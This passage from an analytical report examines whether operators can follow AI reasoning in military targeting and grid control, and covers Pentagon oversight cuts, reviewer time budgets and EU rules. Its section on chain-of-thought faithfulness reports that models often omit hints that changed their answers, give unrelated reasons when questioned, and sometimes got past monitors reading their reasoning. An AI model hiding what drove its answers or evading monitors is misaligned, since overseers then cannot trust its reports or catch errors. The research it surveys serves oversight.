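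The team first asked the clinicians what explanations they needed, but the clinicians found it hard to answer in the abstract. The team then let them try the system on ten infants and studied the questions the clinicians asked. It chose explanations partly for their effect on trust, which doesn't mean the explanations were false. This is a medical case, but developers of military or grid software could have the same motive.

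Buyers' beliefs matter most for adoption because buyers decide before most operators have used a system. They need only believe that operators will be able to follow the model's reasoning, even if they can't follow it themselves. That belief can make accidents seem less likely, as in the earlier game between two states. GAO found that officials at all five agencies it examined had trouble getting access to technical experts, whom some considered essential for judging suppliers' proposals. Without that help, a buyer may find it easier to assess a screen showing the model's stated reasons than a test of whether those reasons match how the model reached its output.

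Buyers can ask for better evidence. Pentagon guidance issued in October 2026 lets them require documents about a language model and seek details of its training and evaluation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. But the guidance is meant to promote factual accuracy and political neutrality, not to help operators follow the model's reasoning.

Operators may not share the buyers' belief. Many grid operators are sceptical of new tools, and Pentagon staff may have to use AI whatever they think of it. Operators can also value a model's explanation without believing it is complete. Choi and colleagues note that grid operators must document and justify their actions, and an explanation from the model can help them do so.

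It is less clear that buyers insist on explanations. ERCOT's statement that hard-to-explain models slow adoption suggests that some do. But officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because they wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Explainability can't have been a firm condition of that early funding, though it may have made later buyers more comfortable.

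## Can operators in fact follow a model's reasoning?

Operators can read a language model's written reasoning, but they can't count on it to include everything that changed the answer. In several experiments, explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations help most when they make advice quick to check, and a plan to reroute power is easier to check than a judgement about someone's allegiance. It is less clear that overconfidence in explanations leads organisations to adopt AI, because the experiments described here tested users rather than buyers.

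Whether an explanation matches how a model reached its output and whether it helps anyone decide are separate questions that each need their own evidence. An accurate explanation may not help, as with the false alarm from the iced-up wind sensor, and one that misdescribes the model can still help, for instance by pointing a dispatcher to a real overload.

### Do models mention what changed their answers?

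Nobody can yet read a large model's full calculation, so researchers add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's supposed opinion and an answer in the question's metadata.

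Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful hints, such as a claim of unauthorised access to the answer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens (words or parts of words) when it left the hint out and 1,439 when it mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation may be less complete than a short one.

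Omissions like these could mislead a dispatcher who asks a model how to relieve an overloaded line. Suppose the shift log already contains a colleague's suggestion, and the model adopts it but writes a page about power flows without mentioning the log. The dispatcher would wrongly think that the colleague and the model had reached the same remedy independently.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models were least likely to mention a hint about their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

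DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in this test, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention may explain the difference. Because the rate depends on the test, operators cannot tell from any of these figures how often a particular system will omit something important.

Whether operators can follow a model's reasoning also depends on which text they see. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publicly reveal their models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Their customers may therefore not see influences that are mentioned only in the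 raw chain of thought.

Operators may learn some of what a model omitted by asking it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) tested 11 models in over 9,000 cases and found that they almost never mentioned hints unprompted but acknowledged them when asked.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They inserted a sentence into a model's chain of thought, such as an instruction, with a reason, to leave Albert Einstein off a list of great scientists. The three models they tested included the expected name more than 99% of the time without the insertion, and between 7% and 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the reason.

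The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. The models gave the inserted reason between 14% and 71% of the time when it was mild, but only between 1% and 18% of the time when it was hatred of humans. Otherwise they offered unrelated reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

This case is artificial because the researchers wrote the inserted reason. But an operator who asks why a plan leaves out an obvious option is asking the same kind of question, and the model may give a reason that had no effect on the plan.

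Problems also appear without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Models that write a long chain of thought before answering did better but still weren't fully reliable. In 2026 tests, models could sometimes get past AI monitors that read their reasoning, according to OpenAI and Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

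### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete rather than false when it leaves out a hint. A model performs a huge number of calculations, and no short text can list them all.

Researchers applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had helped to produce it. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed another test.

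Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times. Over 16 attempts, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker. Some omissions therefore seem to depend on what the model selects to include in a given answer, but others persist however often someone asks.

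The objection weakens the claim that written reasoning is mere decoration, but an account that omits one factor can still mislead an operator if the model was wrong about that factor.

How much the written steps affect the answer seems to depend on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a small model had solved correctly, planted an error in one step of its reasoning, removed the steps after it, and made the model continue from there.

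| Type of question | Model's normal accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu planted different kinds of errors in different subjects, but harder tasks also produced more wrong answers when the kind of error was the same. On easy problems the model mostly ignored the faulty step, so a sound-looking chain of thought is little evidence of how the model reached its answer. A mistake in the text of a hard problem's chain of thought is a serious warning that the answer may be wrong too. An operator with little time would do better to check the reasoning behind difficult recommendations than behind routine ones.

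Even when some steps matter, a reader may not be able to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models finish the same solution 50 times from each point in the reasoning, then calculated:

importance of a step = share reaching the original answer after it − share reaching it before

In one geometry problem, two steps looked like routine self-checks, but only one made a difference. It uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. AI judges that read the text beat a simple baseline at finding the important steps, but fell well short of the best achievable score. Du and colleagues didn't test human readers.

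Most of these experiments used models older or smaller than the best ones now on sale, so newer models may behave differently. Outsiders will find it hard to check this while companies keep the raw text private.

### What can researchers see inside a model?

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its reasoning with its internal workings. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the sum of numbers near 36 and 60, while other parts calculated more exactly. The model gave the right answer, but when someone asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying, which it had not used.

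Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Most of its successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). A control-room assistant that combines live grid data with an operator's question is much harder to explain.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence as a current risk of research into models' internal calculations. If researchers examine 30% of a model's calculations and find nothing dangerous, there may still be something dangerous in the other 70%. Researchers also often study a simpler stand-in for the model, which may produce the same outputs through different calculations.

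Careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete too. In 2023 researchers explained how tiny networks had learned a type of algebra. In 2024 another team called that explanation incomplete and proposed an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Preparing one of the more detailed kinds of analysis for a much larger model, with nine billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger still.

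Some newer tools produce plain English, including one from Anthropic that turns a model's internal activity into text. The tool's second component tries to rebuild the activity from that text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the text included material missing from the model's written reasoning. This can alert researchers to an omission. But the tool is trained to produce text that allows a good reconstruction, and such text may not describe the activity accurately.

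### Early experiments on explanations

Understanding a model is difficult even for specialists. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two popular explanation tools. They interviewed six people, watched another 11 use the tools to look for problems in a data set and a model, and surveyed 197 more. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the tools showed how much factors such as age contributed to its predictions.

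The researchers had planted faults for the 11 data scientists to find. To create one, they changed the ages of some high earners to 38, the average, so the model treated 38-year-olds as unusually likely to be well paid. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested models simple enough for anyone to read. Across several experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The experiments varied whether the model used two or eight facts about each flat and whether participants could see its calculation.

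People were best at predicting the model's output when it used two facts and displayed its calculation, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People can also understand how a model works and still miss its errors. Those who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

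Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave about 1,600 people advice from AI that was roughly as accurate as they were. Some participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and the same behavior in a control room would be automation bias.

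### What newer experiments found

Language models write more fluent explanations than those earlier tools, but these don't always improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of varying persuasiveness and found no meaningful gain in accuracy. People relied more on the AI's predictions, and their reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower and their timing less predictable, a drawback for a dispatcher with 15 minutes to fix an overload.

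*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on LSAT questions. The model alone answered 60% of the questions correctly.

| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Right answer despite wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
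| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Overall accuracy combines the two middle columns:

overall accuracy = (share of advice that is right × acceptance rate) + (share that is wrong × recovery rate)

When 60% of the advice was good, people who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time (0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5%), 24 percentage points more than people who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more good advice. The other eight came from recovering more often from bad advice, so in this case explanations did help people catch mistakes.

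The same behaviour would be less useful with a better model. If the advice were right 95% of the time and people accepted and rejected it at the same rates, their accuracy would be about 87%, so they would do better to accept all of it. In practice, they might trust a better model more.

The table also shows that displaying probabilities helped people recover from wrong advice but led them to reject more correct advice, and overall accuracy fell slightly. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier research in which information about a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice.

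Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. One of their conditions used explanations written by human experts, and expert-written explanations produced only a seven-point gain in the 2026 study. The newer language-model explanations may have been better. LSAT questions also suit explanations because the text contains everything a person needs to test the argument, whereas a targeting analyst usually has to look elsewhere for the facts.

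### When is advice cheap to check?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations helped less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced reliance on wrong advice.

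On this view, a person has reason to check when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance a check catches the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a dispatcher thinks that 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check catches 90% of errors, and each error costs $10,000. A check is then worth $900. If it costs $200 in staff time, the dispatcher should do it. A useful explanation lowers that cost by naming the line to examine and the load to expect. A persuasive explanation may instead convince the dispatcher that only 1% of recommendations are wrong. The check then seems worth only $90, and the dispatcher stops checking even though the software makes as many mistakes as before. (All of these figures are invented.)

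Advice about the grid is often easy to check because, as in the eGridGPT design, a simulation can test a remedy however the model chose it. But a faulty sensor reading would distort both the model's advice and the simulation, and the dispatcher may not have time to simulate every alternative.

A judgement about a person's allegiance is much harder to check. An analyst could confirm within minutes that a man changed phones and shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, but both facts could also be true of a civilian, as with Lavender's scores. Even if the model's explanation is clear and accurate, confirming it is unlikely to reveal that the model has mistaken a civilian for a militant.

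Independent evidence, for example from a source who knows the man, could expose it. But that evidence takes longer to get, and the Israeli army required less of it once the war began.

Some military judgements are easier to verify than this. A second sensor can show whether a truck carries a rocket launcher, and analysts can recheck the original video. But the sensor can't show why a man is travelling in an ordinary car, which was the question in the Barisha strike.

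Some scientists use AI whose workings they can't follow. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's software for predicting protein structures. Biologists can check its predictions in a laboratory. Mitchell still wants a model to reach the right answer for the right reason, because that is grounds for trusting it on the next problem.

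### Should people use models they can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can understand directly, rather than on opaque models with explanations added afterward. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which.

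Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data fits meaningful columns, such as age and number of past convictions. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used and whose formula is secret.

Utilities have plenty of tabular data, such as the age, load and temperature of each transformer. Rudin has worked with Con Edison, New York's electricity company, on predicting fires and explosions in its manholes. A utility could therefore realistically use a readable model to rank equipment by risk, and could test whether an opaque model was accurate enough to justify the loss of readability.

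Readable models are harder to build for video because a single pixel means little on its own. Rudin's team has developed image models that compare parts of a picture with examples from training. But as with a heat map, an analyst might not know which feature of the matching part influenced the model's decision. Readable language models are even harder to build. In the 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe several designs meant to make large networks more transparent, but deployed systems still mostly use conventional designs.

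Readable models also don't guarantee that people will notice mistakes. In the experiment with New York flats, people who could see exactly how the model calculated a price corrected its worst errors less well than people who couldn't. Rudin's proposal ensures that the explanation matches the model, but operators may still need a warning that a case is unusual. Engineers and auditors, who have more time than operators, would benefit more directly from a model they can inspect line by line.

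### Does overconfidence lead organisations to adopt AI?

Overconfidence would increase adoption only if buyers overestimated how well they or their operators can follow a model's reasoning, and therefore approved systems they would otherwise reject.

There is some evidence that people who work with AI overestimate what explanations show. The data scientists in Kaur's study did so despite their technical training. Barez and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher for papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27) and medicine (16 of 42), though these groups are small. The count covers researchers rather than buyers, and some authors may have called their model interpretable to make it more attractive.

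The experiments also show that explanations can increase reliance on advice, including wrong advice. But their participants already had the system, and nobody asked them whether an organisation should buy it. The same is true of the West Point cadets, who responded to a label about testing rather than to an explanation. DARPA's volunteers preferred AI that explained its decisions, but they didn't have to weigh explanations against price, speed or accuracy.

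Statements from organisations bear more directly on the decision to buy. ERCOT has said hard-to-explain models slow adoption, and the developers of the cerebral palsy software feared clinicians would reject it without explanations. Both statements suggest that explanations can make adoption more likely, but neither suggests that buyers are overconfident. A utility may adopt a forecasting tool because it correctly believes its staff can check the forecasts.

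An organisation that wants AI for its speed may also decide to buy it first and cite the model's explanations later to reassure critics. Confidence in the explanations would then be a result of the decision rather than a cause.

A better test would randomly divide procurement officials into three groups and show them all the same system with the same accuracy record. The first group would see no explanations, and the other two would see the system's explanations. The third group would also try to predict the system's output in ten new cases and learn their scores before deciding whether to adopt the system.

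Suppose 40% of officials in the group without explanations approved the system, compared with 60% in the group that saw explanations and 45% in the group that also learned how well they had predicted the system. Explanations would have raised approval by 20 points, and learning their scores would have lowered it by 15. If the officials had predicted the system badly, that would be good evidence that overconfidence increases approval, at least when the choice is hypothetical.

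Purchase records could show whether the same thing happens with real money. A utility might reject an opaque tool, then buy it once it has an explanation panel, even though it is no more accurate. Researchers could then test whether the panel helps the utility's dispatchers spot the tool's mistakes.

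## How do these pressures change human oversight?

All four drivers can weaken human oversight even when a person still formally approves every decision. The clearest signs so far are at the Pentagon, which has cut the office that oversees weapons testing and left most of its responsible-AI posts empty. In its new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon also expects that AI will one day start actions on its own. For power grids and similar services, US and allied agencies want people to keep making the safety decisions, but the EU's legal duty of human oversight doesn't start until December 2027.

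### How long does each reviewer get?

The US Army's goal for Maven is 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to hit or dismiss. The time available for each decision is:

review time in seconds = number of reviewers × 3,600 ÷ decisions per hour

At 1,000 decisions an hour, a team of 20 people, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, would have 72 seconds for each decision if they divided the work equally. A single officer who had to approve all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each.

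The figure of 72 seconds per decision assumes that decisions arrive evenly, that each gets the same amount of time from one person, and that all 20 people do nothing but review. In practice they also direct sensors and match weapons to targets, so they would have less time. If two people had to check each decision, the time would fall to 36 seconds even if all 20 did nothing but review.

However, many of the 1,000 would be easy to dismiss, such as a tractor that the software has marked as a rocket launcher. Suppose 900 of them take ten seconds each. They would use 9,000 of the cell's 72,000 seconds, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. If one officer had to approve all of those 100, that officer would still have only 36 seconds for each.

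Approval therefore limits targeting more than analysis does. Ten minutes may be enough to point a second sensor at a truck, but one officer approving 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an estimate of the civilian harm. The Army could appoint more approvers. It would need five if each target took three minutes, the shortest vetting time that The Washington Post's sources described in Israel. It would need about 28 if each took 17 minutes, the time Elliott's figures imply for Israel's military lawyers, and it would then probably have to delegate the decision to more junior officers.

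Actual wars have been slower than the Army's goal. US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 14 an hour. One person approving them around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. The military had many approvers and had prepared some targets in advance, so each approver could have spent longer on a target.

### What each driver does to a review

If an army uses AI to cut a team from 20 people to ten and keeps the same pace of decisions, each decision gets half as much staff time. Keeping all 20 and doubling the pace has the same effect. The Pentagon as a whole has fewer people to check anything. It eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and had no plan to review the effects, according to *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026). The cuts don't show that AI replaced those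 people, or that many of them reviewed its output.

**Speed.** Suppose a commander receives 100 possible strikes on trucks every hour and needs a minute to review each one. The backlog grows by 40 an hour, so after three hours 120 are waiting, and many of the trucks will have driven away. To keep up, the commander can decide faster, delegate, or let the software act unless someone objects.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, anticipates that last option. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the doctrine says people start each action today but describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon hasn't published the new text, so the latest public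 version is the 2018 edition, the source of the six targeting steps described earlier.

When a person has to approve each attack, none goes ahead while they look away, but when they only monitor the software, attacks go ahead unless they intervene. If the software starts 100 attacks an hour, one or two will go ahead unchecked when the monitor looks away for a minute.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This statement describes current practice, while the new chapter is about the future. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

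**Distrust of people.** A human veto can look harmful if the only measure is the number of mistakes. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes and ten are wrong. An officer blocks six of the wrong ones but also nine of the 90 right ones. The software alone would make ten mistakes. With the officer there are 13, because four wrong strikes still go ahead and nine right ones do not.

The officer's veto has prevented six wrongful strikes but caused nine missed targets. It is worth keeping if a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target, though someone who already doubts human judgement could conclude that the officer should be removed. There is little sign that such distrust shaped the new doctrine, since the reasons Bloomberg quotes from it are speed and rivals, not the poor judgement of American officers.

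An official who is short of testers may skip proper testing and rely on a panel that displays explanations of the model's outputs. A supplier can demonstrate the panel in an afternoon, while proper testing takes independent staff, realistic data and often months. But the panel can't show how often the model is wrong.

Some buyers adopt AI models without believing they can follow them. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, in a government survey of Pentagon AI projects, an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

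When operators have less time, other people have to catch more of the software's errors before operators receive it. At the Pentagon, that work falls partly to the people who write its AI guidance and those who oversee weapons testing, and both groups are understaffed.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI programme

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, explains how the work is divided. The chief digital and AI office issues guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. A small Responsible AI Division inside the AI office has two tasks that can conflict: building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and streamlining rules that get in the way of adoption.

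By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI contains 64 actions, 29 of which were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times.

Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other services' practices while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

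The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, or 126 for each person in the division. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ratio exaggerates the division's workload because the services are supposed to supervise their own projects. But the services also depend on the division for advice, and officials in GAO's survey said more access to experts on the guidelines would help them.

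GAO sent that survey to ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Special Operations Command and the agency that ran much of Maven. Each answered for one project, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

| What officials said about their project | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| They had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| They had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
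| Someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment | 7 (the other 3 didn't know) |
| They had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| None of the project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |

The tenets are those in the Pentagon's 2021 memo. According to KJZZ, some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why officials didn't yet know about monitoring. The four teams that reported no risks may have safer systems, or they may not have looked as hard, so finding risks isn't necessarily a bad sign.

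Bot Mutiny reports a more practical reason for weak oversight. A Marine Corps respondent said the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place.

Ten hand-picked projects can't represent 378. The officials also answered between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so their answers can't show how his deadlines affected oversight. They do suggest that some of the gaps existed before the strategy.

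GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was restructuring. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in that office, sees the reorganisation as an opportunity to "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network, but delivering software faster would not by itself provide enough people to check it.

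### Fewer people to oversee weapons testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether new weapons work as intended before troops get them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced its capacity to oversee tests.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
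|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The totals are sums of the posts GAO lists for each team. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126, which would make the cut larger. The cyber team has regained nearly all its posts, while the land team has regained about a quarter.

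The number of weapons programmes that the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from staff cuts. The average workload still rose, from about three programmes per post to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults.

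Oversight is weakest for the programmes the Pentagon is trying to move fastest. Its "middle tier" route lets programmes skip some of the usual purchasing steps. The Pentagon's testing office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110. Some staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

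GAO identified a risk but didn't confirm any case in which a faulty weapon reached troops undetected. That is only mildly reassuring, because a testing office with fewer people is also less likely to find faults. The audit covers all kinds of weapons, and the office may never review software that only recommends targets, so the figures are better evidence about the Pentagon's attitude to testing than about Maven.

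The cuts fit two of the drivers, cost and speed. Hegseth projected that they would save $300 million a year, and later said of his wider purchasing reforms, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting a greater chance of buying something flawed so that troops get it sooner. Neither reason depends on believing that operators can follow a model's reasoning.

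### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack or set a minimum time for review. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

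Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack. Missile defence can require a fast response, but the Patriot accidents showed that a supervised system doing this task can also kill friendly crews.

The Pentagon's review of lethal autonomous weapons had little visible effect in its early years. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps no project met the criteria for review, or developers kept a person in the loop to avoid it, which would be an effect of the policy. In August 2023 a Pentagon expert said the process had started but gave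 no details.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgement.

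The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 version of the directive applies until a new one replaces it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has generally said little about how it applies the directive.

A revision could also extend oversight. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a single weapon system, which would require a new definition. The new definition would cover arrangements like the ICRC's hypothetical chain of advisory programs. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

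### Guidance for power grids and factories

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published guidance for infrastructure operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, together with the FBI, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operators are not legally required to follow it.

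The agencies treat poor explainability as a safety problem. If engineers can't tell why a model wrongly recommended closing a valve, they will struggle to diagnose the error or show an auditor what happened. Even when a model's recommendations can be explained, the agencies want operators to test it before it affects equipment, monitor it afterwards and keep a way to run the plant without it.

Staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. In the Seattle example, an operator who had stopped doing the calculation in their head wouldn't notice if a faulty model gave an overload of 5% instead of about 35%.

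In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. Suppose software now handles 38 of the 40 overloads an operator used to deal with each year. The operator gets the other two, probably the strangest, and has had almost no chance to practice. Simulator training can replace some of that practice, but it takes up some of the staff time the software was supposed to save.

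The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in operational technology, and they hold people ultimately responsible for safety. By that standard, a language model could search manuals or draft a plan to relieve an overloaded line, but not decide whether the plan was safe. The eGridGPT design comes close to meeting that standard, because a simulation tests each proposal and an operator chooses.

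Operators who remain responsible for a decision don't get more time to make it. A dispatcher with 15 minutes to fix a serious overload can spend five minutes on each proposal if the software shows three, but only one minute on each if it shows 15. Phone calls reduce that time further. A control room can leave more time to review each proposal by limiting how many the software shows.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

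The EU's AI Act is law, not just guidance. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the Act, they also need to be aware of automation bias.

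Employers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A dispatcher whose manager had forbidden overruling the software wouldn't meet that standard, even if the dispatcher could see that a recommendation was wrong.

The Act does not specify how many reviewers there must be or how much time each one gets. It requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on some kinds of biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, but it has no such rule for power grids. A utility could therefore train one dispatcher well, provide a stop button, and still send that dispatcher more recommendations than anyone could check.

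Much of what utilities use AI for also falls outside the duty. A safety component protects people or equipment, so a tool that searches manuals or an ordinary demand forecast probably isn't one. Software that shuts down a line when it detects a fire could well be one.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt from the duty unless their makers significantly change the design. That gives suppliers some reason to sell early, though utilities buy slowly and may prefer a product that already meets the standard.

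The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use a targeting system like Maven without meeting the Act's requirements, though the law of war would still apply. If a company sold the same software to run a power grid, the exemption wouldn't cover that use.

### Does good oversight speed up adoption?

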